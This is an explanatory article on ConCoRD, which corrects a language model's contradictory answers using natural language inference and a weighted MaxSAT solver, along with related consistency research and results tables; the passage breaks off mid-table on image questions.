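# ConCoRD: making a language model's answers consistent with natural language inference and MaxSAT

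## Why language models contradict themselves, and the first repair with a solver

Language models sometimes give answers that cannot all be true. For example, Macaw, a question-answering model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* gives this example and proposes a remedy, ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), that leaves the question-answering model unchanged. A second model estimates which answers imply or contradict one another, and a solver picks the answers that best fit both models. Mitchell, Noh and six colleagues at Stanford University presented the paper in 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

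Researchers in this area call a statement a model's "belief" if the model affirms it when asked, without implying anything about inner states. Accuracy is agreement between beliefs and the facts, while consistency is agreement among the beliefs themselves, under rules such as "whatever is a bird has feet". Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, where an incorrect prediction disagrees with known truth and an inconsistent one breaks a known rule. A model can be consistent without being accurate. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square meter, which is consistent but useless. When beliefs contradict each other, however, at least one must be wrong. This is true of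 Macaw's three answers about sparrows, birds and feet, although the contradiction alone does not show which answer is wrong.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) traces such clashes to an assumption behind current practice that developers can specify and evaluate a model's behavior on each input separately. On this account, a model can get full credit for its answers about birds, and nothing in training or testing penalizes it for contradicting them in its answer about sparrows.

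### Contradictions in older and newer models

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest case, where the same factual question is worded differently. They wrote 328 fill-in-the-blank paraphrases covering 38 kinds of relation and found that every model they tried had poor consistency, which varied widely between relations.

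Models have improved a great deal since then, and many now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they still contradict themselves on easy material. Lin and colleagues had twelve models compare every pair within sets of twenty dated items, and also compare the positions of American cities and states. They drew each answer about dates as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the arrows form a loop, with A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer is wrong. The inconsistency score is the share of arrows that must be reversed to remove every loop. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so the published scores are upper bounds. On a set of ancient items, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5% and OpenAI's o4-mini 14.7%, against 56% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. On American cities, the two reasoning models scored about 1% at most.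 Computing these scores doesn't require an answer key. Lin and colleagues did use one for a further test on a family tree, so the figures there are error rates, but DeepSeek-R1 also clearly contradicted itself in that test by making the same person a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested newer models on 350 families of five questions. Each family has a base question, such as whether cats are mammals, and four rewordings whose correct answers follow from the base answer, such as a version with a double negation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the base questions right, but it got all five questions right in only 86.6% of the families. Although the second figure reflects correctness as well as consistency, wrong base answers can account for at most 1.1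 of the 13.4 percentage points lost, so most of the loss must come from contradictions. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had the same base accuracy but got all five right in only 60.3% of the families, while o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, did so in 96.9%. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 overall. At high reasoning effort, its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% because it kept answering "cannot be determined" when an answer did follow.

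*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a different kind of contradiction in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced something meant to fit a concept and then, in a separate call, judged whether it did. A Gemini 2.5 model described the six-yard line on a soccer field, listed its attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged a valid example of their own and 0.60 when they judged a list of examples.

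Models contradict themselves far less when the same question is simply repeated. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 clear questions twenty times each. Another model sorted the twenty answers to each question into incompatible positions. The average was the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradiction. Unlike the sparrow example, this test never links one question to another. Together, the 2026 results suggest that recent models mostly give consistent answers when a question is repeated, but contradict themselves more often when only logic connects two questions.

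### From retraining to a solver

Before 2021, most repairs changed the model itself. Li and colleagues worked on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "a poodle is a dog" entails "a poodle is an animal", contradicts "a poodle is a bird", and is neutral toward "a poodle is asleep". Logical rules connect these three labels. If one sentence entails a second, and the second contradicts a third, then the first must contradict the third. Li and colleagues turned such rules into training losses, the penalties that training tries to reduce, so that a model was penalized for breaking a rule as well as for predicting the wrong label. Elazar and colleagues also proposed a special training loss, and other groups added logically related questions to the training data.

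Retraining requires money and data, and it can harm a model's performance on tasks outside the new training set. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) also note in *BeliefBank* that earlier work of this type reported little or no gain in accuracy. They left the model unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards with a solver for the weighted MaxSAT problem.

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of labeling a set of statements true or false so that every condition on a list holds. If the conditions conflict, no such labeling exists. In weighted MaxSAT, each condition has a weight, and the goal is to find the labeling that minimizes the total weight of the broken conditions. A condition that a labeling may break, adding its weight to that total, is called a soft constraint.

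Two statements are enough to see it work. Suppose a model affirms "a poodle is a dog" with confidence 0.9 and denies "a poodle has a tail" with confidence 0.6, and suppose the rule "if a poodle is a dog, it has a tail" has weight 0.8. The solver treats the model's two answers as soft constraints too, each with its confidence as the weight. There are four possible labelings:

| A poodle is a dog | A poodle has a tail | Broken constraints | Cost |
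|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | the model's answer on tails | 0.6 |
| true | false | the rule | 0.8 |
| false | false | the model's answer on dogs | 0.9 |
| false | true | both of the model's answers | 1.5 |

The first line has the lowest penalty, so the solver changes the answer about tails from no to yes, which is called a flip. If the model had answered no about the tail with confidence 0.85, breaking the rule would have had the lowest penalty, and the solver would have left the contradiction in place.

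### BeliefBank

BeliefBank adds a memory to a fixed model, here the T5-large version of Macaw. For each yes-or-no question about an animal or plant, the system stores the statement in question, Macaw's answer and its confidence. Questions arrive in ten batches. After each batch, the solver runs over all of Macaw's answers so far, using a tuned factor to scale the model's confidences against the rule weights. The system then overwrites any stored answer that differs from the labeling with the lowest total penalty.

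The rules came from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts. Kassner and colleagues picked 121 general concepts, such as "mammal" and "dog", turned the facts about them into rules such as "X is a dog → X has a tail", and filtered the results by hand, which left 1,836 implications. They added 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories, such as dog and bird, each written as two rules. To find these pairs, they assumed that categories under the same heading in a taxonomy never overlap, which is an approximation.

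They also wrote weaker rules that run backward, from "X has a tail" to "X is a dog, or a cat, or …", listing every entity with a tail. Without these, the solver could avoid a rule about dogs with little penalty by deciding that the poodle is not a dog. The backward rules penalize that choice because it leaves the poodle with a tail but makes it none of the animals on the list. The implications and exclusions share one weight, and the backward rules share another. The authors tuned both weights on 1,072 facts about seven entities held out from the main test.

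The main test needed thousands of true and false labels, and the authors did not write them all by hand. For each of 85 animals and plants they put its name into the rules, found the statements that no other statement implied, and labeled those themselves. They then passed the labels along the rules. If someone has marked "a poodle is a dog" as true, the label for "a poodle has a tail" follows automatically. The authors call the 12,525 resulting labels "silver" rather than gold, because a rule that holds for most dogs may fail for a particular one. (Mitchell and colleagues, who used the same collection for ConCoRD, count 12,636 facts and 4,060 rules.)

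False statements far outnumber true ones in this collection, so a model that answered no to everything would get most questions right. Kassner and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, recall is the share of true statements to which it answers yes, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

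A model that always answers no has a recall of zero, and so an F1 of zero. Macaw answered yes too often. It affirmed nearly every true statement, but also many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". Its recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%, for an F1 of roughly 70%.

They measured consistency with a metric adapted from Li and colleagues. A rule applies when the model affirms its condition, and the answers violate it when they also contradict its conclusion. For example, Macaw's answers about the sparrow violate the rule "X is a bird → X has feet". The consistency score is 1 − τ, where τ is the number of violated rules divided by the number of applicable ones. If twenty rules apply and the answers violate five, the score is 75%.

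Besides the solver, the authors tried a second mechanism, feedback, which puts earlier answers in front of a new question. Asked outright whether swallows have gills, Macaw answers yes. With its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish placed before the question, it answers no. After the last batch the scores stood as follows, in percent:

| System | F1 | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
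| Feedback, random earlier answers on the same entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, most relevant earlier answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver alone | 85.8 | 96.0 |

The solver alone raised F1 by 16.5 points, and adding relevant feedback brought it only slightly higher, to 86.6. Most of the solver's gain came as answers accumulated. After the first batch its F1 was only 72.3, because the solver has little evidence for judging an answer when few other answers bear on it. In the second row of the table, accuracy rose by more than eight points while consistency did not change.

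The solver enforced the same rules that produced most of the labels, so changing an answer to fit the rules also tends to make it match its label. The improvement might have been smaller on a test with independently written labels.

Macaw affirmed both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate, which breaks an exclusion rule. The solver could remove the contradiction by rejecting either statement. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have broken many other rules, including the one that connects it with "a pine is a tree", which Macaw also affirmed. Rejecting "a pine is a vertebrate" carried a much smaller penalty, so the solver rejected that false statement.

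The same arithmetic led to a mistake about rats. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules weakly connected such properties with being a cat. The combined weight of these rules exceeded that of Macaw's correct answer plus a strong rule against counting rats as felines, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Kassner and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the number of rules and their weights, even after automatic tuning.

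The larger obstacle was the rules. People had to select them, check them and match them to a fixed set of simple sentences about animals and plants, so the rules could not help with other subjects. Kassner and colleagues give an example from another subject, in which a model answered that oxygen is colorless but, when asked for its color, said it is blue. They suggested asking the model for the rules, at the risk of more noise, or using an NLI system to recognize when a stored belief meets a rule's condition. Mitchell and colleagues went further and dropped written rules. In ConCoRD, an NLI model estimates which of the available answers support or contradict one another.

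## Estimating how answers bear on one another

Developers train NLI models on pairs of plain sentences, but a question-answering model gives short answers to questions, such as "Yes" to "Is a pigeon a living thing?" ConCoRD therefore first rewrites each question and its answer as a statement, in this case "A pigeon is a living thing."

Mitchell and colleagues made the converter by fine-tuning T5, a general text-to-text model from Google, on 67,000 examples. About 61,000 came from QA2D, a collection of questions and answers that paid online workers had rewritten as statements. The rest were half of BeliefBank's facts. The converter's wording matched the reference on 63% of validation examples. Some mismatches are harmless, as when the converter wrote that Kuhn saw the history of science as a competing paradigm and the reference had the plural.

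### The relation model

The statements then go in ordered pairs to the relation model, an NLI model that Mitchell and colleagues also left unchanged. It gives a probability to each possible relation, and ConCoRD keeps the most probable one:

$$r = \arg\max_{r'} \; p_\phi(r' \mid b_1, b_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two statements and $\phi$ stands for the relation model's weights. The order matters because entailment can run in one direction only: a dog must be an animal, but an animal need not be a dog. If the model finds entailment in both directions, ConCoRD records the statements as equivalent. If the most probable relation is "none", the pair produces no constraint.

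ConCoRD also drops any relation whose probability is below a threshold, λ. With λ at 0.85, a contradiction estimated at 0.95 becomes a soft constraint, while an entailment estimated at 0.70 is dropped. Automatic tuning chose values of 0.855 and 0.873 for the two Macaw models on BeliefBank, but values between 0.41 and 0.54 for a harder set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the best setting depends on how complex the statements are, because this affects how reliable the relation model is. The exact value seems to matter little. When they tuned ConCoRD on questions about images, almost any λ could give the best result if it was paired with a suitable β, the weight of the base model against the relation model.

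The number of comparisons grows quickly, since *n* statements form *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. BeliefBank has about 149 statements, and so roughly 22,000 pairs, per animal or plant. With the largest NLI models, preparing the answers and relations for the seven entities used in tuning took up to two hours on one graphics card.

### The BeliefBank test

Mitchell and colleagues turned each BeliefBank fact into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" They used BeliefBank's 1,072 held-out facts for tuning and its 12,636 main facts for testing. They always gave the converter the answer "yes" so that the relation model compared positive statements. When Macaw's answer was "no", ConCoRD recorded that answer as marking the statement false.

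ConCoRD tested two sizes of Macaw, with 770 million and three billion parameters. For comparison, it ran the same solver with BeliefBank's hand-collected rules in place of the estimated relations.

| System | Macaw-Large, F1 | Macaw-Large, consistency | Macaw-3B, F1 | Macaw-3B, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| ConCoRD | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.947 |
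| Solver with hand-collected rules | 0.862 | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.936 |

ConCoRD raised F1 by about eight points for both models, and the smaller model with ConCoRD did better than the larger one without it. These gains are hard to compare with those in the BeliefBank paper, where Macaw-Large started from an F1 of only 69.3%.

The estimated relations also gave a higher F1 than the hand-collected rules, which surprised Mitchell and colleagues. They suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better here than strictly applying fixed rules. This is plausible because some of the rules are only approximately true. But the relation model can also link pairs of statements that no written rule covers, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

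The consistency scores are closer. The hand-collected rules did better with Macaw-Large but slightly worse with Macaw-3B, even though the score is based on violations of those same rules. Using the rules does not guarantee the best score because they are soft constraints.

For Macaw-3B, ConCoRD changed 1,000 answers. It corrected 723 errors and introduced 277 new ones, a net gain of 446 correct answers. Over 12,636 questions, this raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, less than half the 7.6-point rise in F1. F1 rose more because it does not count false statements that the model correctly denies, and these make up most of the collection. More than a quarter of the changes were mistakes, so a user could not be confident that any particular changed answer was right.

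The gains in F1 and consistency are not independent evidence because, as in the test by Kassner and colleagues, most of the labels come from the rules that define the consistency score. The overlap is less direct here, since ConCoRD does not use the rules when it corrects answers. The run that did use them had the lower F1.

The test facts were also used to develop the statement converter. Half were in its training data, and the other half were in the validation data that determined when training stopped. The converter does not choose answers, so the overlap would most likely help by giving the relation model cleaner sentences than it would get on a new subject. Mitchell and colleagues did not try a converter trained without BeliefBank, so it is unknown whether the overlap affected the result.

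A retrained model can score higher than ConCoRD on the same facts if written rules are available. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) fine-tunes Macaw-Large to make its answers more likely to satisfy BeliefBank's rules. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal". The rule that flowers are mortal fails only if the first statement is true and the second false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The rule holds with a probability of 0.37, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of 0.37.

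After training on 796 facts about the seven tuning entities, the model reached an F1 of 0.96 and a consistency score of 0.99 on the 85 test entities. Calanzone and colleagues list ConCoRD at 0.91 on both measures. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, without the rules, gave an F1 of 0.03 because the model learned to call almost everything false. The results of the rule-based training also depended on which facts were used. With a random 5% of the tuning facts, its F1 was 0.81, no better than the original model's, although its consistency score rose from 0.83 to 0.92. This method trains directly on the rules that produced the labels, so the overlap between them affects its scores more than ConCoRD's.

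### Which relations help, and which NLI model

To see which relations mattered, Mitchell and colleagues removed either the entailments or the contradictions and tuned β and λ again. The F1 scores on BeliefBank were:

| Base model | No correction | Contradictions only | Entailments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.865 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

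Most of the gain for Macaw-Large came from contradictions, while for Macaw-3B most of it came from entailments. With entailments alone, Macaw-Large did slightly worse than with no correction. The two models answered the same questions, so how much each type of relation helps seems to depend on which errors the base model makes. On the image and search questions, using only one type of relation changed the score by at most 1.5 points.

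They also compared three NLI models. Two were RoBERTa-Large models, one trained on MultiNLI, a broad collection of sentence pairs, and the other on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool existing NLI models. The third was ALBERT-XXL, also trained on ANLI. Scores are accuracy for the image questions and F1 for the other two tests.

| Relation model | BeliefBank | Image questions | Search questions |
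|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, ANLI | 0.931 | 0.706 | 0.344 |
| RoBERTa-Large, MultiNLI | 0.918 | 0.706 | 0.346 |
| ALBERT-XXL, ANLI | 0.892 | 0.689 | 0.351 |

No NLI model was best on every task. ALBERT-XXL came first on the search questions and last on the other two. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that ConCoRD would improve as NLI models improve, but they concede it is not obvious what makes an NLI model suit a particular problem. So anyone applying ConCoRD to a new subject needs some questions with known answers to choose an NLI model.

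### Contradictions that no pair reveals

The main limit of this design is that every estimated relation links only two statements, and a better NLI model would not remove it. The sparrow contradiction involves three statements, because "A sparrow is a bird" implies that a sparrow has feet only if birds have feet. An NLI model may still label "A sparrow is a bird" and "A sparrow does not have feet" as a contradiction, since it probably learned that fact about birds in training. Such background knowledge is often enough on BeliefBank, where a typical rule infers one everyday property from another. It does not help when the missing premise is specific to the case, such as which of two keys opens a certain door.

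He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that claims can agree in every pair and still clash as a set. Their simplest example amounts to three switches, each either on or off, and three claims:

- A and B are in different positions.
- B and C are in different positions.
- C and A are in different positions.

Any two of these claims can be true together. But if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C must be in the same position, so the third claim, that A and C differ, is false. Even a perfect relation model would find no contradiction in any pair, so ConCoRD would have no constraints and its solver would keep all three claims. The solver weighs all the constraints together, but it cannot use one that the relation model cannot express.

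Checking groups of three would not solve the problem in general. The proof uses any number of items, one fewer label than items, and a claim for each pair of items that their labels differ. For example, four guests sharing three hotel rooms form six pairs, which gives six claims that the two guests in a pair have different rooms. Any five of these claims can be true together, but not all six.

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, compared the two approaches by asking GPT-4o to judge the consistency of sets of statements, either pair by pair or as a whole. In the pairwise version, one clashing pair was enough to mark the set as inconsistent. They scored the results with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent sets. On a collection that included contradictions spread over three or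 more sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.493 pair by pair and 0.710 on whole sets.

The gap was even wider, 0.566 against 0.926, on a second collection in which every inconsistent set contains a clashing pair. A perfect pairwise checker would have made no mistakes there. The problem was false alarms, which accumulate as sets grow. A set of 14 statements has 91 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags 5% of compatible pairs, with independent errors, will flag a consistent set of that size about 99% of the time. ConCoRD is less prone to this problem because λ removes doubtful relations and a single false contradiction only adds a penalty.

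Song and colleagues also trained a small model to score whole sets, by showing it a consistent and an inconsistent set together and penalizing it unless the inconsistent one scored higher by a margin. The model reached at least 0.98 on whichever collection it was trained on, but only 0.43 to 0.51 on the other. It also did much worse on contradictions that GPT-4o had produced itself, classifying 68.7% of the answer sets correctly, compared with 59.9% when GPT-4o checked its own answers.

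### Repairing whole sets

He and colleagues developed a repair method, QXR, that asks a language model whether a group of claims can all be true. If the answer is no, QXR searches for a minimal conflict, an inconsistent group that becomes consistent when any one of its claims is removed. It splits the claims in half and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both are consistent, the conflict must contain claims from both, so QXR keeps one half in every test while it narrows down the other, and then does the reverse. QXR deletes a claim from the conflict and repeats the process until the language model classifies the remaining claims as consistent.

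The search needs on the order of *k* log *N* questions to find a conflict of *k* claims among *N*. Comparing every pair among 30 claims would take 435 questions.

He and colleagues compared QXR with a single prompt asking the same model for the largest consistent subset. They tested seven models on sets of roughly 30 claims from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER. The single prompt usually removed the contradictions but also discarded many sound claims. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 61.7% of the claims it should have kept with the single prompt and 95.7% with QXR, while the share of kept claims that belonged in the set fell slightly, from 99.7% to 97.5%. QXR had the higher F1 for all seven models on VitaminC and for six on FEVER. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.989 with the single prompt and 0.964 with QXR. On retrieved documents that gave conflicting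 answers, QXR raised the scores of four of five models and slightly lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These experiments do not show that QXR is better than pairwise checking, because He and colleagues did not test a pairwise NLI baseline. They argue that such a baseline needs too many comparisons, cannot guarantee that a whole set is consistent, and does not by itself return the largest consistent subset. But every conflict they planted in VitaminC is between two claims, so a good pairwise checker could in principle find them all. ConCoRD also shows that a solver can use pairwise relations to choose statements. The proof establishes that pairwise checks cannot detect some conflicts, but how often such conflicts occur in real answers is unknown.

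QXR's task is also easier than ConCoRD's, because deleting either of two contradictory claims earns full credit, whereas ConCoRD has to pick the true one. He and colleagues propose weighting claims so that less reliable ones are deleted first, but they did not test this.

Another way past the pairwise limit is to translate answers into formal logic. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built 390 case files, each with written premises and several linked questions. A scheduling file, for example, might state the capacity of a room and then ask which meetings can overlap. For each question, a language model labels a statement as proved, refuted or left open by the premises. It then writes its answer as a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the premises and all the answers so far can be true together. If they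 cannot, the solver identifies a group of conflicting answers, which can be any size, and the language model revises one or more of them.

The solver method raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's question sets with fully compatible answers from 0.56 to 0.94, and the accuracy of its individual answers from 0.80 to 0.85. The other four models in the main test improved by similar amounts. Sampling 20 answers to each question and taking the most frequent, a common alternative, gave DeepSeek-R1 a slightly higher accuracy of 0.86, but only 0.63 of its answer sets were consistent. This took 2.75 times the original running time, compared with 1.55 times for the solver method.

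The accuracy gain is more informative than the consistency gain, because the method enforces the same condition that the consistency measure tests. If two attempts at repair fail, the method replaces the clashing answer with "unknown", which cannot contradict anything. Salla and colleagues report that the overall share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so this rule does not explain most of the improvement.

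The method depends on an accurate translation into logic, which annotators judged correct in about 93% of a sample. It also needs the relevant premises in writing. An everyday question about a sparrow doesn't state that birds have feet, so that fact has to come from somewhere else. ConCoRD relies on the relation model for such facts, while REFLEX, a later system by Kassner and others, prompts the base model for rules that can have several premises.

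## Choosing a consistent set of answers with weighted MaxSAT

ConCoRD uses a factor graph to combine the base model's probabilities with the estimated relations. The graph scores a set of choices by multiplying functions called factors, each of which depends on only a few of the choices. ConCoRD takes its final answers from the set with the highest score.

### The factor graph

For each question, ConCoRD takes the base model's most probable answers and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each candidate becomes a statement that can be true or false. Three kinds of factor then determine the score:

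- A candidate labeled true multiplies the score by its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base model's probability for it. A candidate labeled false leaves the score unchanged.
- A broken relation multiplies the score by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the relation model's probability for that relation. An intact relation leaves the score unchanged.
- A question with no true candidate, or with more than one, multiplies the score by zero. This rules out any labeling that does not give each question exactly one answer.

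The setting β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the exponent on the odds, and 1 − β is the exponent on the penalties. For any labeling with one answer per question, the score is

$$\prod_{\text{chosen answers}} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta} \;\times \prod_{\text{broken relations}} (1-q)^{1-\beta}.$$

With β at 1, the penalties disappear and ConCoRD returns the base model's original answers. With β at 0, only the relations count.

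Each yes-or-no question in BeliefBank has a single statement that the solver may label true or false. The rule of one true candidate per question cannot apply, because it would prevent the solver from changing any answer.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a base model that names Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The probabilities here are made up for illustration. For Afghanistan, the base model gives Tbilisi 0.55 and Kabul 0.45. For Georgia, it gives Tbilisi 0.9 and another city 0.1. The relation model gives a probability of 0.9 to a contradiction between the two statements about Tbilisi. Before the exponents, the four possible pairs of answers have these scores:

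| Afghanistan | Georgia | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 × 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.82 × 9 | 7.4 |
| Tbilisi | another city | 1.22 × 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Kabul | another city | 0.82 × 0.11 | 0.09 |

If β is 0.5, both exponents are one half, so each score becomes its square root, the order stays the same, and Kabul and Tbilisi have the highest score. The base model rated Tbilisi only slightly above Kabul for Afghanistan, so changing that answer lowers the score only slightly. Changing the answer about Georgia would lower it more, because the base model rated Tbilisi much higher than the alternatives there. With β above about 0.85, the penalty for the contradiction would be too weak, and Tbilisi would remain the answer to both questions.

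### From products to weighted clauses

A MaxSAT solver adds weights, whereas the factor graph multiplies factors. Logarithms turn one into the other, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, and the labeling with the largest product also has the largest sum. Each factor becomes one or more clauses, which are conditions of the form "this or that":

| Factor | Clause | Weight |
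|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | A | β ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
| A contradicts B | not A, or not B | (1 − β) ln(1/(1 − *q*)) |
| A entails B | not A, or B | (1 − β) ln(1/(1 − *q*)) |
| A and B are the only candidates for a question | A or B; not A, or not B | none, because the solver may not break them |

In the example, Tbilisi has a weight of 0.10 as the capital of Afghanistan, and Kabul has −0.10. For Georgia, Tbilisi has a weight of 1.10 and the other city has −1.10. The contradiction between the two Tbilisi answers has a weight of 1.15. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia satisfies clauses with a total weight of −0.10 + 1.10 + 1.15 = 2.15, while choosing Tbilisi for both gives only 0.10 + 1.10 = 1.20. Maximizing the weight of the satisfied clauses is equivalent to minimizing the weight of the broken ones.

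Any candidate with a probability below 0.5 has a negative weight, which has the same effect as a positive weight on its negation. The standard MaxSAT file format does not support negative or decimal weights, but PySAT, a Python library that includes the RC2 solver ConCoRD uses, accepts both.

In the earlier poodle example, the weights were the confidences themselves. ConCoRD instead uses log-odds, which separate high confidences much more sharply and so make near-certain answers much harder to overturn. For example, raising a probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to the raw confidence but more than doubles the log-odds, from 2.20 to 4.60.

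The translation to weighted MaxSAT predates ConCoRD. *Using Weighted MAX-SAT Engines to Solve MPE* (Park, 2002) reduced the general problem of finding the most probable state of a probabilistic model to weighted MaxSAT. RC2 (*RC2*, 2019) solves such problems by repeatedly calling an ordinary SAT solver. It first checks whether all the clauses can be satisfied together. If they can't, the SAT solver returns a group of soft clauses that can't all be satisfied. RC2 relaxes that group, adds the smallest weight in it to a running total of the weight that must go unsatisfied, and checks again. It stops when the SAT solver finds a labeling that satisfies the clauses as relaxed. RC2 won both the weighted and unweighted categories of the main track of the 2018 MaxSAT Evaluation, a solver competition.

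A simpler procedure can come close to a MaxSAT solver in accuracy. Before ConCoRD, *Improving Logical Consistency in Pre-Trained Language Models using Natural Language Inference*, a student project by Agarwal, Tew and Tzen that Mitchell mentored, compared the two on batches of 100 BeliefBank statements. The simpler procedure scored each answer by combining Macaw's confidence with the average support from the other answers. It flipped the lowest-scoring answer if its score fell below a threshold, then recalculated the scores, making at most seven flips per batch. The students gave the solver the same kind of evidence, using raw probabilities as weights.

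| Method | F1 | Consistency score | Good flips | Bad flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 0.787 | 0.826 | – | – |
| One flip at a time | 0.833 | 0.858 | 446 | 39 |
| MaxSAT solver | 0.829 | 0.896 | 721 | 304 |

The solver produced more consistent answers, but its net gain of 417 correct answers was almost the same as the simpler procedure's 407, and it introduced nearly eight times as many new errors. This result may not apply to ConCoRD, which uses different weights and a different solver, and Mitchell and colleagues did not repeat the comparison.

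### Entailment correction

A single mistake can count against a true belief when entailment is applied strictly. Suppose "a beaver is a mammal" entails ten other statements, each entailment has an estimated probability of 0.9, and nine of the statements are labeled true and one false. Labeling "a beaver is a mammal" true breaks one relation and multiplies the score by 0.1. Labeling it false breaks none, since an if-then rule holds automatically when its condition is false. The nine statements labeled true do not offset this penalty, even though the tenth label may be wrong or the relation model may have found an entailment that does not exist.

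Mitchell and colleagues therefore tried a different factor for entailments, which favors cases where both the belief and its consequence are true:

| Belief | Consequence | Ordinary factor | Corrected factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 |
| true | false | 1 − *q* | 1 − *q* |
| false | true or false | 1 | √(1 − *q*) |

With the corrected factor, calling the beaver a mammal still multiplies the score by 0.1, but denying it multiplies the score by √0.1 ten times, or by 0.00001 in total. If all the entailments have the same probability, the correction makes the relations favor a belief when fewer than half of its consequences are false, as in a majority vote.

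The formula printed in the paper differs from this table. Its middle case gives the factor 1 − *q* when the belief and the consequence are both false, and the milder √(1 − *q*) applies when the belief is true and the consequence is false. This would penalize a combination that satisfies the entailment more heavily than the only one that breaks it. Mitchell and colleagues explain that they wanted only to favor one way of satisfying an entailment over the others, so the middle case is almost certainly a misprint and was meant to cover a true belief with a false consequence.

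The correction can favor a false belief whose consequences are mostly true. Most of what follows from "a poodle is a cat" is true of a poodle, including that it has fur, four legs and a tail, so the correction raises the score of this false belief. To reject it, ConCoRD has to rely on contradictions, such as the one between being a cat and being a dog. BeliefBank's solver made a similar mistake about the rat.

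The correction helped in five of the six model combinations that Mitchell and colleagues tested, although they describe the improvement as consistent. They measured F1 for Macaw and accuracy for LXMERT and ViLT, two models that answer questions about images.

| Base model | Training data of relation model | No ConCoRD | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | ANLI | 0.831 | 0.909 | 0.914 |
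| Macaw-3B | ANLI | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| LXMERT | MultiNLI | 0.656 | 0.701 | 0.706 |
| LXMERT | ANLI | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| ViLT | MultiNLI | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| ViLT | ANLI | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.814 |

The correction helped Macaw-3B the most, accounting for more than half of ConCoRD's total gain with that model. Most of the other differences were about a point or less.

### Questions about images

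Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on a wider range of answers than yes and no using ConVQA, a collection of images with groups of related questions. For a picture of a brown horse, a group might include "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" ConCoRD took the two most probable answers to each question and looked for relations between answers to different questions in the group. The test covered 6,751 questions about 725 images.

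A method that only chooses between two candidate answers cannot be correct when both are wrong. The last row shows the best possible result, obtained by choosing the correct answer whenever it is one of the two.

| System | LXMERT, accuracy | LXMERT, perfect consistency | ViLT, accuracy | ViLT, perfect consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
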